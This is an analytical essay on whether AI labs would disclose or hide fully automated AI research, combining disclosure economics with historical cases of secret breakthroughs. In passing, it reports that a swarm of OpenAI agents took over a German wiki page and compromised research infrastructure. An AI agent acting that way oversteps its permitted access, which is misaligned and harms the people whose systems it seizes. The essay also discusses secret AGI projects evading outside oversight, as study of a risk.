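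The interviews also took place before most of the disclosures of 2026. One startup founder thought people overrated the chances of secrecy, because labs must keep raising money and "holding a model back is expensive". So far, the founder looks about half right about whether labs will release their models. OpenAI was running experiments with its Astra model in July 2026 and put it on sale in early September, but within days it revealed that it had a stronger, unreleased model.

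### Kokotajlo's prediction of secrecy

In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, published in 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, predicts that a company that built artificial general intelligence (AGI) would by default keep its existence a closely guarded secret for some months. AGI here means AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. Only the company's leaders, its security staff and a few teams would know what the system could do, and they would be using it to automate research and build stronger systems.

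Kokotajlo guessed that the public typically heard of a new capability three to nine months after it first existed at a leading lab. The leaders of an AGI project would try to keep their secret for longer. They would worry about public backlash and competitors racing to catch up, and might privately worry that someone would slow them down or shut them down. Kokotajlo compares them with the leaders of the Manhattan Project, who hid it from Congress partly because they feared losing their funding.

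The companies' disclosures since then fit the prediction poorly. Altman announced OpenAI's target of an automated research intern almost a year before the company said it had met the target, and called such goals the "core thrust of our research program", according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. Most of the known delays in publishing automation figures have been at or below the bottom of Kokotajlo's range, although Google's for AlphaEvolve and Anthropic's for its February figure were longer. In September, OpenAI publicized its unreleased model by announcing that the model had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, as Axios reported.

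Still, this is not quite the test Kokotajlo had in mind. OpenAI's leaders talked openly about the arrival of AGI when they released Astra, but OpenAI defines AGI as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, which is a lower bar than matching the best humans at everything. Partial automation is also hard to hide. Because OpenAI's whole research organisation now uses agents in its daily work, many people know roughly how well the agents perform. Kokotajlo expects secrecy to get easier as AI replaces the staff who would otherwise have to know.

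The companies have also been selective about what they disclose. Fortune reported that shortly before OpenAI announced its research intern, evidence emerged that a swarm of its agents had taken over a German wiki page and that the company had not disclosed this. OpenAI was open that same week about the more serious compromise of its research infrastructure, but the episode shows that a lab can publish its milestones promptly and still leave outsiders to discover some of its failures.

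Kokotajlo used to think that secrecy was safer because an announcement would make rivals race harder. By 2025 he believed that rivals would race about as hard as they could anyway, and that the Chinese government would find out whether or not the American public did. The Soviet Union learned about the Manhattan Project while Congress still didn't know about it. If Kokotajlo is right, a lab loses less by announcing than its leaders may think, but the announcement is also unlikely to discourage rivals.

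Kokotajlo wanted companies to publish their best internal scores on every capability they measure, which OpenAI's capabilities index partly does. He also wanted them to give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to the models they use internally. Anthropic's plan to host embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with access to its data and staff, is a much smaller step.

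### The charge of hype

Other critics complain that labs announce too much. On 1 June 2026 Anthropic (2026) disclosed that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1 for its planned share sale, and three days later it published *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic had recently become the most valuable AI lab, at $965 billion, and Nolan reported that some observers wondered whether the warning was meant to stir up excitement before the sale. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) noted that critics had long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", or presenting its products as so good that they are dangerous. The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026) reported similar complaints about OpenAI.

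The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected to the evidence, not just the timing. In *No need to panic about Anthropic's new blog*, he called the document something of a "bait and switch" because it raised the fear of losing control over AI but showed only faster coding under human direction. He accepted that the progress was real. His objection had some force in June, when most of Anthropic's figures were about code. It is weaker now that Anthropic has reported that Claude leads about a quarter of its research, although people still supervise that work.

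A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Against credulous AI hype*, suggests that Anthropic published claims about a model before releasing it because the model was not ready and the company wanted to build excitement before its share sale. Whatever the motive, outsiders cannot test such claims without access to the model. Full automation would make this problem worse, because a lab that had achieved it might well keep its best model to itself. Its announcement would then look like the hype that critics expect.

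In Anthropic's defence, calling for a slowdown is unlikely to attract investors. InvestmentNews' *Why would an AI company headed for an IPO* (2026) noted how odd it seemed for a company approaching a trillion-dollar valuation to do this. The Miami Herald reported advice that investors should model pauses and forced stops, which would cap the revenue that justifies today's prices.

But Anthropic said it would expect to slow down or pause only if other leading developers verifiably did the same, and Nolan thought such an agreement unlikely with several labs about to sell shares. A company risks little by making a conditional offer if it doubts the condition will be met. In February Anthropic had also dropped its pledge not to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping alone "wouldn't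 actually help anyone".

The Miami Herald proposed treating the warning as real if the language about slowing down survived the lawyers and bankers and appeared among the risk factors in the public S-1. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) publicly on 26 October, and the result was mixed. In *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, Ortutay (2026) counted 93 pages of risk factors in the 335-page filing, compared with 38 in SpaceX's filing of more than 250 pages. Anthropic warned that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. Nolan reported that it also told investors its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research".

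Anthropic did warn investors about automation, but its willingness to slow down came through less clearly. Mowshowitz thought that the company played down both the danger and its readiness to make real sacrifices for safety, and that it left any slowdown to the industry as a whole. Warning investors is also an easier test to pass than it looks, because listing a risk gives a company some protection if the risk comes true and its shareholders sue.

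The behaviour of some employees is harder to explain as marketing. When Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon. According to Axios, Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10% and added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Such statements seem unlikely to help sell shares, so at least some of the people giving the warnings evidently believe them.

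A lab may sincerely believe a figure and still publish it at a convenient time, and neither its sincerity nor its timing shows whether the figure is right. An outside check is more useful than a guess about motives, and METR's estimate in November supported Anthropic's claim that its progress had sped up.

### What would tip the balance

Whether a lab benefits from an announcement depends largely on how far ahead it is. A lab with a narrow lead has the most reason to fear that rivals will use the news. It also has the least to gain by waiting, since a rival might reach the same point a few weeks later and get the credit and the investment.

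A lab that is far ahead can worry less about rivals and more about anyone who could make it stop. Automation also makes each undisturbed month more valuable. If AI is improving twice as fast as before, six months of silence allows what used to be a year of progress. If it is improving ten times as fast, six months allows what used to be five years of progress.

Tom Davidson, who studies intelligence explosions at the nonprofit Forethought, told Transformer in 2025 that incentives might shift this way once AI systems drove most of a lab's progress, and that keeping the newest models private could then become normal. Most of the researchers Transformer spoke to thought labs were no more than one release ahead of the public. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the startup Mechanize, said of secret models, "The reason they don't release it is that they don't have it." That was plausible in 2025, but it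 would not explain the model OpenAI revealed in September 2026.

A lab that needs to raise money has more reason to announce. Some researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues thought that labs inside large technology companies might find it easier than smaller companies to keep their capabilities internal. The record so far roughly fits this. Anthropic and OpenAI, which depend on outside investors and have been preparing to sell shares, have published the most about automation, while Google DeepMind and Meta have published much less. xAI is an exception, since it said little even though its parent company, SpaceX, was also preparing to go public. The quieter companies may also have said less because they had less to report.

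A lab that fully automated its research would probably still need investors. Once AI does the research, chips become the main limit on how much gets done, so the lab would want to buy more of them. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to need more computing power than the $800 billion worth it has already committed to. A lab could do without investors only if its AI earned enough money directly, or if a government paid.

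A lab also gains less from silence if it expects the secret to get out. If a secret has a 10% chance of getting out each month, it has about a 53% chance of lasting six months. At 30% a month, that chance falls to about 12%, and the lab may prefer to announce the news in its own words before it leaks.

A lab that fears exposure might tell a few people in government early instead of making a public announcement, which could help it keep the secret from everyone else for longer. Kokotajlo expects the leaders of a secret project to bring in the White House, even if they have bad intentions. A president who first heard about the project from a whistleblower might shut it down, but one who already knew would be more likely to see the whistleblower as a traitor. Officials could also help the lab improve its security and discredit leaks.

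## What does the economics of disclosure predict?

Economic models of disclosure start from the fact that investors can learn from a company's silence. If a lab could easily prove that AI had made its progress five times faster but doesn't, investors may reasonably conclude that the true speedup is smaller. A lab that expects this has a reason to disclose. Whether it does depends on how much disclosure would hurt it and how much it can prove to investors without helping its rivals.

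### Why silence tends to unravel

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller of boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may be vague but may not lie. If the label reads "at least six", buyers should conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven could have written "at least seven" and charged more. If there is no label, they should assume that the box is empty. A seller who understands this does best by printing the true number.

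Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who chooses which of several pieces of data about a product to show. The buyer assumes that anything withheld is unfavourable, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", so the salesman discloses everything.

Economists call this process unravelling. Suppose five labs have acceleration factors of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. If a lab discloses its factor, investors value it at that number. They can't tell the silent labs apart, so they value each at the group's average. If all five are silent, that average is 3, so the labs at 4 and 5 gain by disclosing. The average of the remaining three is then 2, so the lab at 3 discloses as well. That leaves two labs with an average of 1.5, so the lab at 2 discloses. The lab at 1 gains nothing by disclosing, but investors know its factor because it is the only lab still silent.

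The result depends on strong assumptions: nobody lies, buyers can check claims for free, disclosure has no other cost, and everyone knows that the seller has the information.

AI labs only partly meet the condition that outsiders can check what is disclosed. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can verify, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague to test. OpenAI's announcement that it had an automated research intern was closer to the doctor's claim. An acceleration factor is more precise, but outsiders need access to internal data to check it, as METR did at Anthropic.

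Grossman's remedy for claims that buyers can't check is a warranty. A lawyer who can't prove their skill can offer to charge $10,000 for winning a case and only $1,000 for losing it. Buyers can see the outcome even if they can't judge the work, and Grossman shows that they should distrust a seller who offers less than a full guarantee. A lab could promise investors better terms if its next model failed to reach a stated score by a stated date. That would show confidence in its research without revealing the method. OpenAI's target dates are a much weaker signal, since investors get nothing if the company misses them.

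Milgrom's result also requires that the buyer can verify the salesman's statement "I have reported everything I know". No outsider can currently verify that about a lab. Milgrom considers a more realistic case, in which the salesman has many pieces of data and the buyer can take in only a few. The salesman then shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer should assume that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. A lab could treat its internal measures of automation the same way, though OpenAI and Anthropic have published some results that a salesman using this strategy would have left out.

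Experiments give little support to the assumption that buyers draw the right conclusion from silence. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), people played a simple game in which a sender could truthfully report a product's quality to a receiver or say nothing. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and according to the 2015 version of the paper, they disclosed less often than the theory predicts. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Senders, who on average guessed correctly how receivers would act, took advantage of this.

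Professional investors may be more suspicious. But a lab's first full automation of its research is a one-time event, so investors will have little chance to learn from experience what a lab's silence about it means.

### When disclosure has a cost

The assumption that disclosure is free also fails for labs. A proprietary cost is economists' term for what a company loses when rivals or regulators act on its information. Suppose disclosure costs each of the five labs a fixed share of its value. The table compares what a lab keeps if it discloses with what it gets if it and every slower lab stay silent. The last column instead assumes that disclosure costs every lab the same amount.

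| Lab's factor | Value if silent with all slower labs | Keeps at a 20% cost | Keeps at a 60% cost | Keeps at a flat cost of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

If disclosure costs a lab 20% of its value, every lab but the slowest discloses. At 60%, none does. The leader, worth 5, would keep only 2 by disclosing, but investors value it at 3 if it stays silent because they take it for an average lab. Its silence also protects the slower labs by holding that average at 3, which is more than any of them could keep by disclosing. Only the slowest lab stays silent when the cost is below 25%, and all of them do when it is above 40%.

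The best-known model of costly disclosure, which the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia published in 1983, assumes a flat cost. As slides by Zhu explain, a manager in this model discloses only news above some threshold, so only the best-placed firms disclose. In the example, the three fastest labs disclose when the flat cost is 0.8, and only the leader does when it is 1.75. Richardson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, notes that the threshold rises with the cost and falls as the information becomes more precise, since withholding a precise figure hurts a firm more. METR's evaluators were very uncertain about Anthropic's acceleration, so by this reasoning silence about such a figure hurts a lab less now than it will once measurement improves.

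The difference between the two kinds of cost matters more as labs speed up. If every factor were ten times larger, a flat cost of 2 would keep only the slowest lab silent, but a 60% cost would still keep all five silent. Under the 60% cost, a leader would disclose only if it were far ahead, with a factor above 10 if the other labs stayed at their original 1 to 4.

Some costs of disclosure are roughly the same whatever the size of the research speedup. An announcement may attract hackers whether the speedup is a factor of 3 or 5, for example. But the loss from rivals copying a method should grow with what the method can do, and a government may react more strongly to a faster lab. *Voluntary Disclosure when Private Information and Proprietary Costs are Jointly Determined* (Verrecchia, Kim and Taylor, 2020) studies this kind of case, in which the cost of disclosure rises with the gap between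 what the firm knows and what investors know. This seems to fit AI labs better than a flat cost does.

The cost also depends on what a lab has to reveal. Suppose that announcing that it has automated AI research costs a lab 20% of its value, and revealing the method costs 60%. The leader then ends up with 4 if it announces only the fact, 3 if it says nothing and 2 if it reveals the method. It will announce the fact if investors will believe it without seeing the method, and stay silent if they won't.

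*Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, a 1986 paper by the accounting scholar Ronald Dye, offers a theory of selective disclosure by managers who hold some information that would reduce the firm's cash flows if disclosed and some that would not. The theory requires that managers can make verifiable announcements. Anthropic came close to meeting this condition when METR published an estimate of the company's pace without the redacted evidence behind it. An outside evaluator can thus reduce what a lab loses by disclosing, if investors trust the evaluator.

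### When silence may mean ignorance

Companies also withhold information that rivals couldn't use. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, set out to explain why managers are reluctant to release information such as earnings forecasts, which would move the share price but not the firm's future earnings. In the model that economists took from this work, managers with bad news can stay silent because investors can't tell them apart from managers who have no news.

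Suppose there are ten labs, disclosure is free, and only half the labs have measured their acceleration. Those five have factors of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the five that haven't measured average 3. The labs at 3, 4 and 5 disclose. The labs at 1 and 2 stay silent, as do the five that haven't measured, and investors value each of the seven at (5 × 3 + 1 + 2)/7, or about 2.6. The unravelling stops there, because disclosing would lower the valuation of the lab at 2. If nine in ten labs had measured, investors would value a silent lab at only about 1.7, and a lab at 2 would disclose.

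This fits the present situation fairly well, because acceleration is hard to measure and a developer that has published no figure may not have one. Lacking a figure is becoming a weaker excuse, though, now that OpenAI and Anthropic both use Epoch AI's list of research tasks. Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* finds that firms disclose more of their news as investors become more likely to know whether a firm has any. Even an outsider who established only that a lab tracks its acceleration would therefore put some pressure on it to publish the figure, though the lab might respond by not measuring.

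Ignorance is a poor explanation for silence about full automation, because a lab would almost certainly know that AI was doing nearly all its research, even if it could not date the change exactly. In Dye's model, as in Verrecchia's, the firms with the best news still disclose it. Dye's model can therefore explain why a lagging lab says nothing, but not why the leader would hide an achievement that investors would reward.

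### When investors and rivals hear the same news

The leader's silence is easier to explain when rivals can also learn from what it discloses. Bhattacharya and Ritter (1983), in *Innovation and Communication*, model firms competing in research. A firm wants to show investors that it is well placed, but it can do so only by disclosing information that also helps its competitors, which reduces the value of what it knows. In a 1980 abstract of the same work, the firm is selling new shares to pay for an investment, much like a lab raising money for chips.

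The sacrifice can also make the signal believable. A lab with ten unpublished techniques could publish two and keep most of its advantage. A lab with only two would have none left if it did the same, so it would be unlikely to do so. Investors could then use the amount a lab published to estimate how much it was withholding.

Labs need money, as the model assumes, but its assumption that a firm can't inform investors without helping competitors fits them less well. A private company can show figures to a few large investors in confidence, and an evaluator can vouch for a number. Those options are less useful to a company selling shares to the public, because its rivals can read the same documents as its investors.

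There is some evidence that disclosing innovations helps firms raise money. *Competition and the Strategic Disclosure of Innovation* (Angenendt and Ganglmair, 2025) cites research by Mohammadi and Khashabi, who found that startups became more likely to get venture capital when the law required their pending patent applications to be published. Angenendt and Ganglmair also find that firms announce pending applications more often in industries where very small firms are common. OpenAI and Anthropic are not small, but like startups, they depend on outside money.

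### Revealing progress to discourage a rival

A firm in a research race may also disclose its progress in the hope that its rivals will give up. *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results* (Gill, 2004) models a leader that has finished the first stage of a project and must decide whether to continue and whether to publish its results. Publishing shows that the leader is committed, which may persuade the follower to quit, but it also helps the follower catch up.

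In Gill's model, disclosure helps the follower more when the leader is further ahead. For example, if first-stage results are scored from 0 to 1 and disclosure closes half the gap between the firms, a follower at 0.3 rises to 0.4 when the leader is at 0.5, and to 0.6 when the leader is at 0.9. When the second stage is moderately expensive and competition between the finished products is weak, the leader therefore publishes fairly good results but keeps very good ones secret, unless disclosure gives away very little. When the second stage is cheap, the leader publishes nothing, because no announcement would make the follower quit. When the second stage is expensive, the leader can publish whenever it continues to that stage, because disclosure always makes the follower quit.

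How much the follower gains depends partly on how much detail the leader must publish to be believed. If a lab must reveal its techniques to prove that it has automated its research, it is in the position of Gill's leader with a very good result. The part of the model about deterring rivals fits badly, since the main labs have kept racing despite each other's announcements.

*Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race* (Kocourek, 2021) models two firms that each need two breakthroughs to win a patent and can prove they have made the first without revealing how. This news discourages a rival that is still working on the first breakthrough, but spurs on a rival that has already made it. In Kocourek's calculations, a firm therefore reveals its success at once only if the research is hard enough that the rival will probably stay behind for a long time. If the research is easy, it never does.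 If the difficulty is in between, each firm would rather wait for the other to reveal first. Once one firm has revealed its breakthrough, the other keeps its own secret for good.

OpenAI and Anthropic have not behaved like this, since each has published figures after the other did. Those figures were about gradual progress rather than a single breakthrough, so the comparison is loose. Kocourek's model also leaves out investors, who give a lab a reason to announce good news after a rival does. The model suggests that a lab that fully automated AI research would gain little by trying to discourage rivals it expected to catch up within months.

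The model closest to automated research is in Kim and Poggi (2025), *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*. Two firms compete for a single prize. Each can develop the product with existing tools or look for a tool that would speed up development. A firm that finds the tool can patent it and sell its rival a licence, or hide it and let the rival waste time searching.

Suppose that, on average, developing a product takes six months with the old tools, finding a new tool takes three months, and developing the product with the new tool takes one month. One firm has found the new tool. If its rival knows this, the rival should stop searching and use the old tools. It then develops at a sixth of the leader's speed, so its chance of winning is (1/6)/(1 + 1/6), or 1 in 7. If the rival doesn't know, it keeps searching. It has a 1 in 4 chance of finding the tool before the leader finishes, and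 then an even chance of winning, or 1 in 8 overall. Hiding the tool raises the leader's chance of winning from about 86% to 87.5%.

That gain is small, but it is worth more when the prize is larger. If a firm that finds the tool independently can always keep using it, hiding the tool is more profitable than licensing it in this example once the prize exceeds about 41 months of one firm's running costs. Similarly, Kim and Poggi's general result is that, with strong protection for independent discovery, firms share their tools when the prize is moderate and conceal them when it is very large.

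A lab that automates AI research has reason to keep it secret, because the prize could be enormous and the lab is unlikely to license its main advantage to a direct competitor. But Kim and Poggi find that hiding a tool gives no informational advantage when the rival would keep looking for it whatever it heard. The leading labs are all trying to automate their research already, and a lab that learned a competitor had succeeded would probably try harder. If so, a lab gains less from hiding its success than the model suggests, though hiding its method remains valuable.

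### A test with press releases

Angenendt and Ganglmair have tested a related model in which a firm can announce that it has a new technology without explaining it. The follower learns from the announcement that the technology is feasible, and that the leader may soon have a patent that makes the follower's version useless without a licence. The more similar the two firms' research is, the more the announcement raises the follower's estimate of its own chance of success. Suppose that estimate was 50% at first. If the correlation between the projects is 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, the estimate rises to 60%, and fear of the patent may still deter the follower. If the correlation is 0.8, the estimate rises to 90%, and the follower may start the project that the leader hoped to prevent.

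The model also predicts that leaders will announce more often in industries where firms retreat when a rival gets stronger than in industries where they fight back.

Angenendt and Ganglmair tested these predictions on 1,797 American press releases from 2015 to 2021 in which firms announced pending patent applications. At least one firm announced a pending application in 35.2% of the 159 industries where rivals tend to retreat, compared with 29.8% of the 151 where they tend to fight back. This gap could easily be due to chance, but the relationship became statistically clearer when they used a graded measure of competition and controlled for the share of very small firms. They also found fewer announcements in industries where firms were more alike, as the model predicts.

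The evidence applies only indirectly to AI labs. Angenendt and Ganglmair measured similarity between companies using product descriptions in annual reports, not the companies' research. They also studied patent applications, which generally become public after 18 months, so a firm that announces early gives up only a temporary secret. A lab that relies on secrecy has no set publication date and no patent to deter competitors.

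Even so, labs that work on similar methods and respond to each other's moves look like the firms the model predicts will stay quiet. Two of them have published a good deal anyway, most likely because they are talking to investors, whom the model leaves out, and because their rivals were already racing.

### When a high factor is bad news

If a government might stop the work, the leader would want to look slow. Suppose officials restrict each of the five labs in proportion to its factor, and assume that each silent lab has the average factor of all the silent labs. The slowest lab has the most to gain by disclosing, since officials would treat it as a 1 instead of a 3. The average of the other four then rises to 3.5, so the lab at 2 discloses next, and the process continues until only the leader is silent. Officials who understood this would treat any silent lab as a 5.

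This reversed unravelling works only if slow labs can prove that they are slow. Kocourek assumes that a firm cannot credibly show that it has not made a breakthrough, and an AI lab would have much the same problem. Even if it opened its records, officials would wonder what it had left out. Without someone inside the labs to check, the fastest lab can hide among slower ones that would prove they are slow if they could.

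A lab also cannot easily look fast to investors and slow to officials. If it announces a fivefold speedup to attract ordinary investors, officials will read the announcement too.

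## How long have breakthroughs in other fields been kept secret?

Disclosure models suggest when a lab might stay silent, but give little idea of how long. Five earlier breakthroughs offer some evidence. Two belonged to governments (the first Soviet atomic bomb and public-key cryptography) and two to private owners (the Wright brothers' aeroplane and Google's tensor processing unit). The fifth, nuclear fission, began with university physicists and passed to governments. No law required any of these holders to report what they had, though some industries now have such laws.

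### Nuclear fission

In December 1938 chemists in Germany found that neutrons could split uranium atoms. The possibility of a bomb was never a secret, and *Nuclear Fission* (1986), a study of how people reacted to the discovery, describes it as "common knowledge" in 1939. Physicists did not yet know whether each split released enough neutrons to split more atoms and sustain a chain reaction.

Weart (1976), in *Scientists with a secret*, reconstructs an attempt to keep Nazi Germany from learning whether splitting uranium releases neutrons. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist then in New York, wanted laboratories outside the dictatorships to share results privately. When he first suggested secrecy to Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, Fermi replied "Nuts!" By mid-March 1939 both men had evidence that splitting uranium releases neutrons, and Fermi reluctantly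 agreed to ask the *Physical Review* to hold back their papers.

Szilard's group then cabled Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris to propose a plan. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Leading British physicists supported the plan, and a rival group in Washington promised to cooperate.

Joliot refused. He disliked secrecy on principle, and his team doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact that seemed to come from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. The French might also struggle to raise money for nuclear power if others published first. A mistaken news release had led them to believe that the main result was already public in America.

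The pause in publishing lasted less than a month. On 22 April the French published an estimate that each fission released three to four neutrons, which prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments. Szilard had wanted Columbia to withhold its results even if the French kept publishing, because Columbia could then read the French results while the French could not read Columbia's. A lab that publishes nothing while its rivals publish has the same advantage today.

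A second attempt succeeded in 1940, when Europe was at war. Szilard and a few others began by withholding individual papers. The most valuable withheld result was probably a measurement by Fermi and a student, Herbert Anderson, which showed that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. Carbon could therefore serve as a reactor's moderator, the material that slows neutrons and makes them more likely to split uranium. George Pegram, who oversaw the Columbia group, asked Fermi not to publish the result.

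Later that year German scientists measured the same quantity, got it wrong and gave up on carbon. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, but never obtained enough of it. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's number might conceivably have changed the course of the war. The Germans already knew a reactor was possible, but a missing detail of the method slowed them.

Some sensitive work still got out. In June 1940 two researchers at Berkeley published the first step towards making plutonium because they had not realised that their work was related to fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a University of Wisconsin physicist, persuaded journal editors to send sensitive papers to a committee before printing them, and within weeks the committee controlled what American journals published about fission. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*,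 the official American account released in August 1945, stresses that the scheme was purely voluntary.

The organisers understood that withholding papers harmed some physicists more than others. Szilard suggested paying young researchers extra, since they had not yet made a name for themselves and needed publications. Breit expected the withheld papers to appear eventually with their original dates and a note on their authors' public spirit.

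The United States revealed the bomb by dropping it on Hiroshima in August 1945, about five years after the censorship began. Some of the basic science behind it took another eight months to appear. APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024) describes letters from the spring of 1946 in which John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, asked colleagues whether to print 18 withheld items. These included the two reports of the discovery of plutonium, which the journal had received in January and March 1941. Tate believed that the shorter pieces contained nothing the Smyth Report had not already indicated, and he printed many of the papers in April.

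### What Flyorov noticed in the journals

Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist who wanted his government to resume nuclear research during the war, noticed that American journals had stopped carrying new papers on nuclear physics. He concluded, correctly, that the Americans had a secret project, and wrote to Stalin in April 1942, according to a 1995 New York Review of Books review of David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb*. Flyorov had helped discover in 1940 that uranium sometimes splits on its own. The lack of any American response to that result is said to have helped convince Soviet scientists that something was going on, according to Ptak, a bookseller who writes about the history of science.

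The letter may have changed little. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* says it is unclear whether Stalin saw it. Soviet intelligence had obtained a British report that a bomb was feasible, almost certainly from the spy John Cairncross. It also had information about a German project. According to The New York Review of Books, it was this intelligence that made Stalin think seriously about resuming the research.

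The censorship was also public. During the war, TIME reported that two national scientific bodies had announced "voluntary censorship" of American scientific publications, and that the *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one.

The shortage of papers in the journals was also ambiguous evidence. The Smyth Report explains that so many physicists had moved into various kinds of war work that Breit's committee soon had almost no papers to review. The journals would have shrunk even if nobody had been building a bomb. Flyorov also couldn't tell from them how far the Americans had got, and in April 1942 they had not yet built a working reactor.

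The inference was possible only because American physicists had published freely until 1940 and then stopped. AI companies already keep most of their valuable methods secret, so a lab that automated its research might not leave a comparable gap in publications.

### The first Soviet atomic test

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, at a site in Kazakhstan, and did not announce it. Burr (2009), introducing a collection of declassified documents, explains that Soviet leaders did not want to give the United States a reason to speed up its own weapons work. According to Physics Today's *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*, hundreds of thousands of people, including construction workers, worked at the project's sites in the late 1940s. Far fewer would have known about the test.

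The Soviet Union's first atomic test, on 29 August 1949, stayed secret for 25 days. On 3 September an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska picked up radioactive dust on its filters. This was the detection system's 112th alert, and the previous 111 had all had natural causes, such as earthquakes, so government scientists and contractors spent almost three weeks checking the result. They flew more sampling missions, analysed the debris at two laboratories and tested rainwater that the navy had been collecting in Alaska and Washington. The Americans also alerted the British, who sent up their own planes.

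The head of the CIA first warned President Truman on 9 September 1949, reporting "an abnormal radio-active contamination" over the North Pacific, according to Foreign Policy. On 23 September, in *Statement by President Truman in Response to First Soviet Nuclear Test*, Truman (1949) said that Americans were entitled to be informed of atomic developments as far as national security allowed, and disclosed that an atomic explosion had occurred in the Soviet Union "within recent weeks". He gave no date and did not explain how the government knew, though Soviet spies at the British embassy learned how it knew anyway.

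American analysts had expected a Soviet bomb much later. In 1948 and 1949 the CIA estimated that mid-1953 was the most probable date, and one office repeated that estimate three days before Truman announced the test, when the air force had already concluded that a bomb had gone off. Few experts expected the detection system to find anything, but it worked because officials had begun setting it up in 1947 and were running it routinely by the spring of 1949. Holloway, in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (1996), judges that the test might have stayed secret if the system had not been ready in time.

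Even after Truman's statement, the Soviet government did not admit to the test, and tried to give the impression that it had possessed the bomb since 1947. A lab that outsiders had caught might similarly claim that it had automated its research long ago and thought the matter unremarkable. Outsiders would then not know when the automation had happened, and they would need that date to judge how fast the lab was moving.

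### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to agree on a secret key. Around 1970 James Ellis, a mathematician at Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, realised that this step might be unnecessary. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical way to avoid it in 1973. His method relies on multiplying two large prime numbers, which is easy, while working back from the product to the primes is extremely hard. Malcolm Williamson, also at GCHQ, found a different method in 1974.

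Academics in the United States independently made the same discoveries and published them in 1976 and 1977. According to the Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*, the ideas of Diffie, one of those academics, underlie most security protocols in regular use on the internet.

GCHQ stayed silent for another two decades after academics published the method in 1976. Ellis observes in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that most scientists want to publish first, but cryptography is worth most when possible adversaries know least. That explains the secrecy up to 1976 better than the secrecy afterwards, when adversaries could read about the method in a library and the main thing GCHQ was still hiding was that it had discovered it first.

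In December 1997 GCHQ put online the first of six papers written between 1970 and 1987, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*. A spokesman attributed the release to the new Labour government's drive for openness. Ellis had died less than a month earlier. Diffie accepted that GCHQ had discovered public-key cryptography in parallel, but ETHW's *Invention of Public-key Cryptography* notes that the academics had already received the public recognition.

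GCHQ may have found its discovery easier to keep secret because it did not fully understand what it had. Schneier points out in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that its mathematicians did not see the discovery as a way for businesses and private citizens to manage their keys, and never thought of digital signatures. People who don't see a large market for an idea have little temptation to announce it. An AI company that had automated its research would almost certainly see the commercial value.

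The case also shows that a method can become public without anyone learning who had it first. If several labs automated their research within a year of each other, the first to announce might not have been the first to do it, and outsiders might take decades to find out.

### The Wright brothers

Wilbur and Orville Wright first flew a powered aeroplane in December 1903. On 5 October 1905 they flew 24 miles in 39 minutes, circling a field near Dayton, Ohio. They stopped flying later that month and did not fly again until May 1908.

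The Wright brothers wanted to sell their aeroplane to a government, and they feared that anyone who got a good look at it could copy it. Even after they received an American patent in May 1906, they refused to show the machine to buyers who had not signed a contract. But they offered to let buyers pay only after a successful trial flight, which is close to the warranty that Grossman recommends.

The Wright brothers refused to show their aeroplane until a buyer had signed a contract, and it took them more than two years to get one. The US War Department had recently spent $50,000 on another inventor's aeroplane, which fell into the Potomac River twice, and it wanted to see a working machine before it would negotiate. Talks with the British and French governments also failed.

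The Wrights never hid that they had flown. They wrote to aeronautical societies about it, a trolley line ran past their field, and a beekeeping magazine carried an eyewitness account in January 1905. Many people did not believe them. A Paris newspaper concluded that the brothers must be either "fliers or liars". *Scientific American* expressed doubts in January 1906, arguing that reporters would surely have found out about the flights, but changed its mind a few months later after writing to witnesses.

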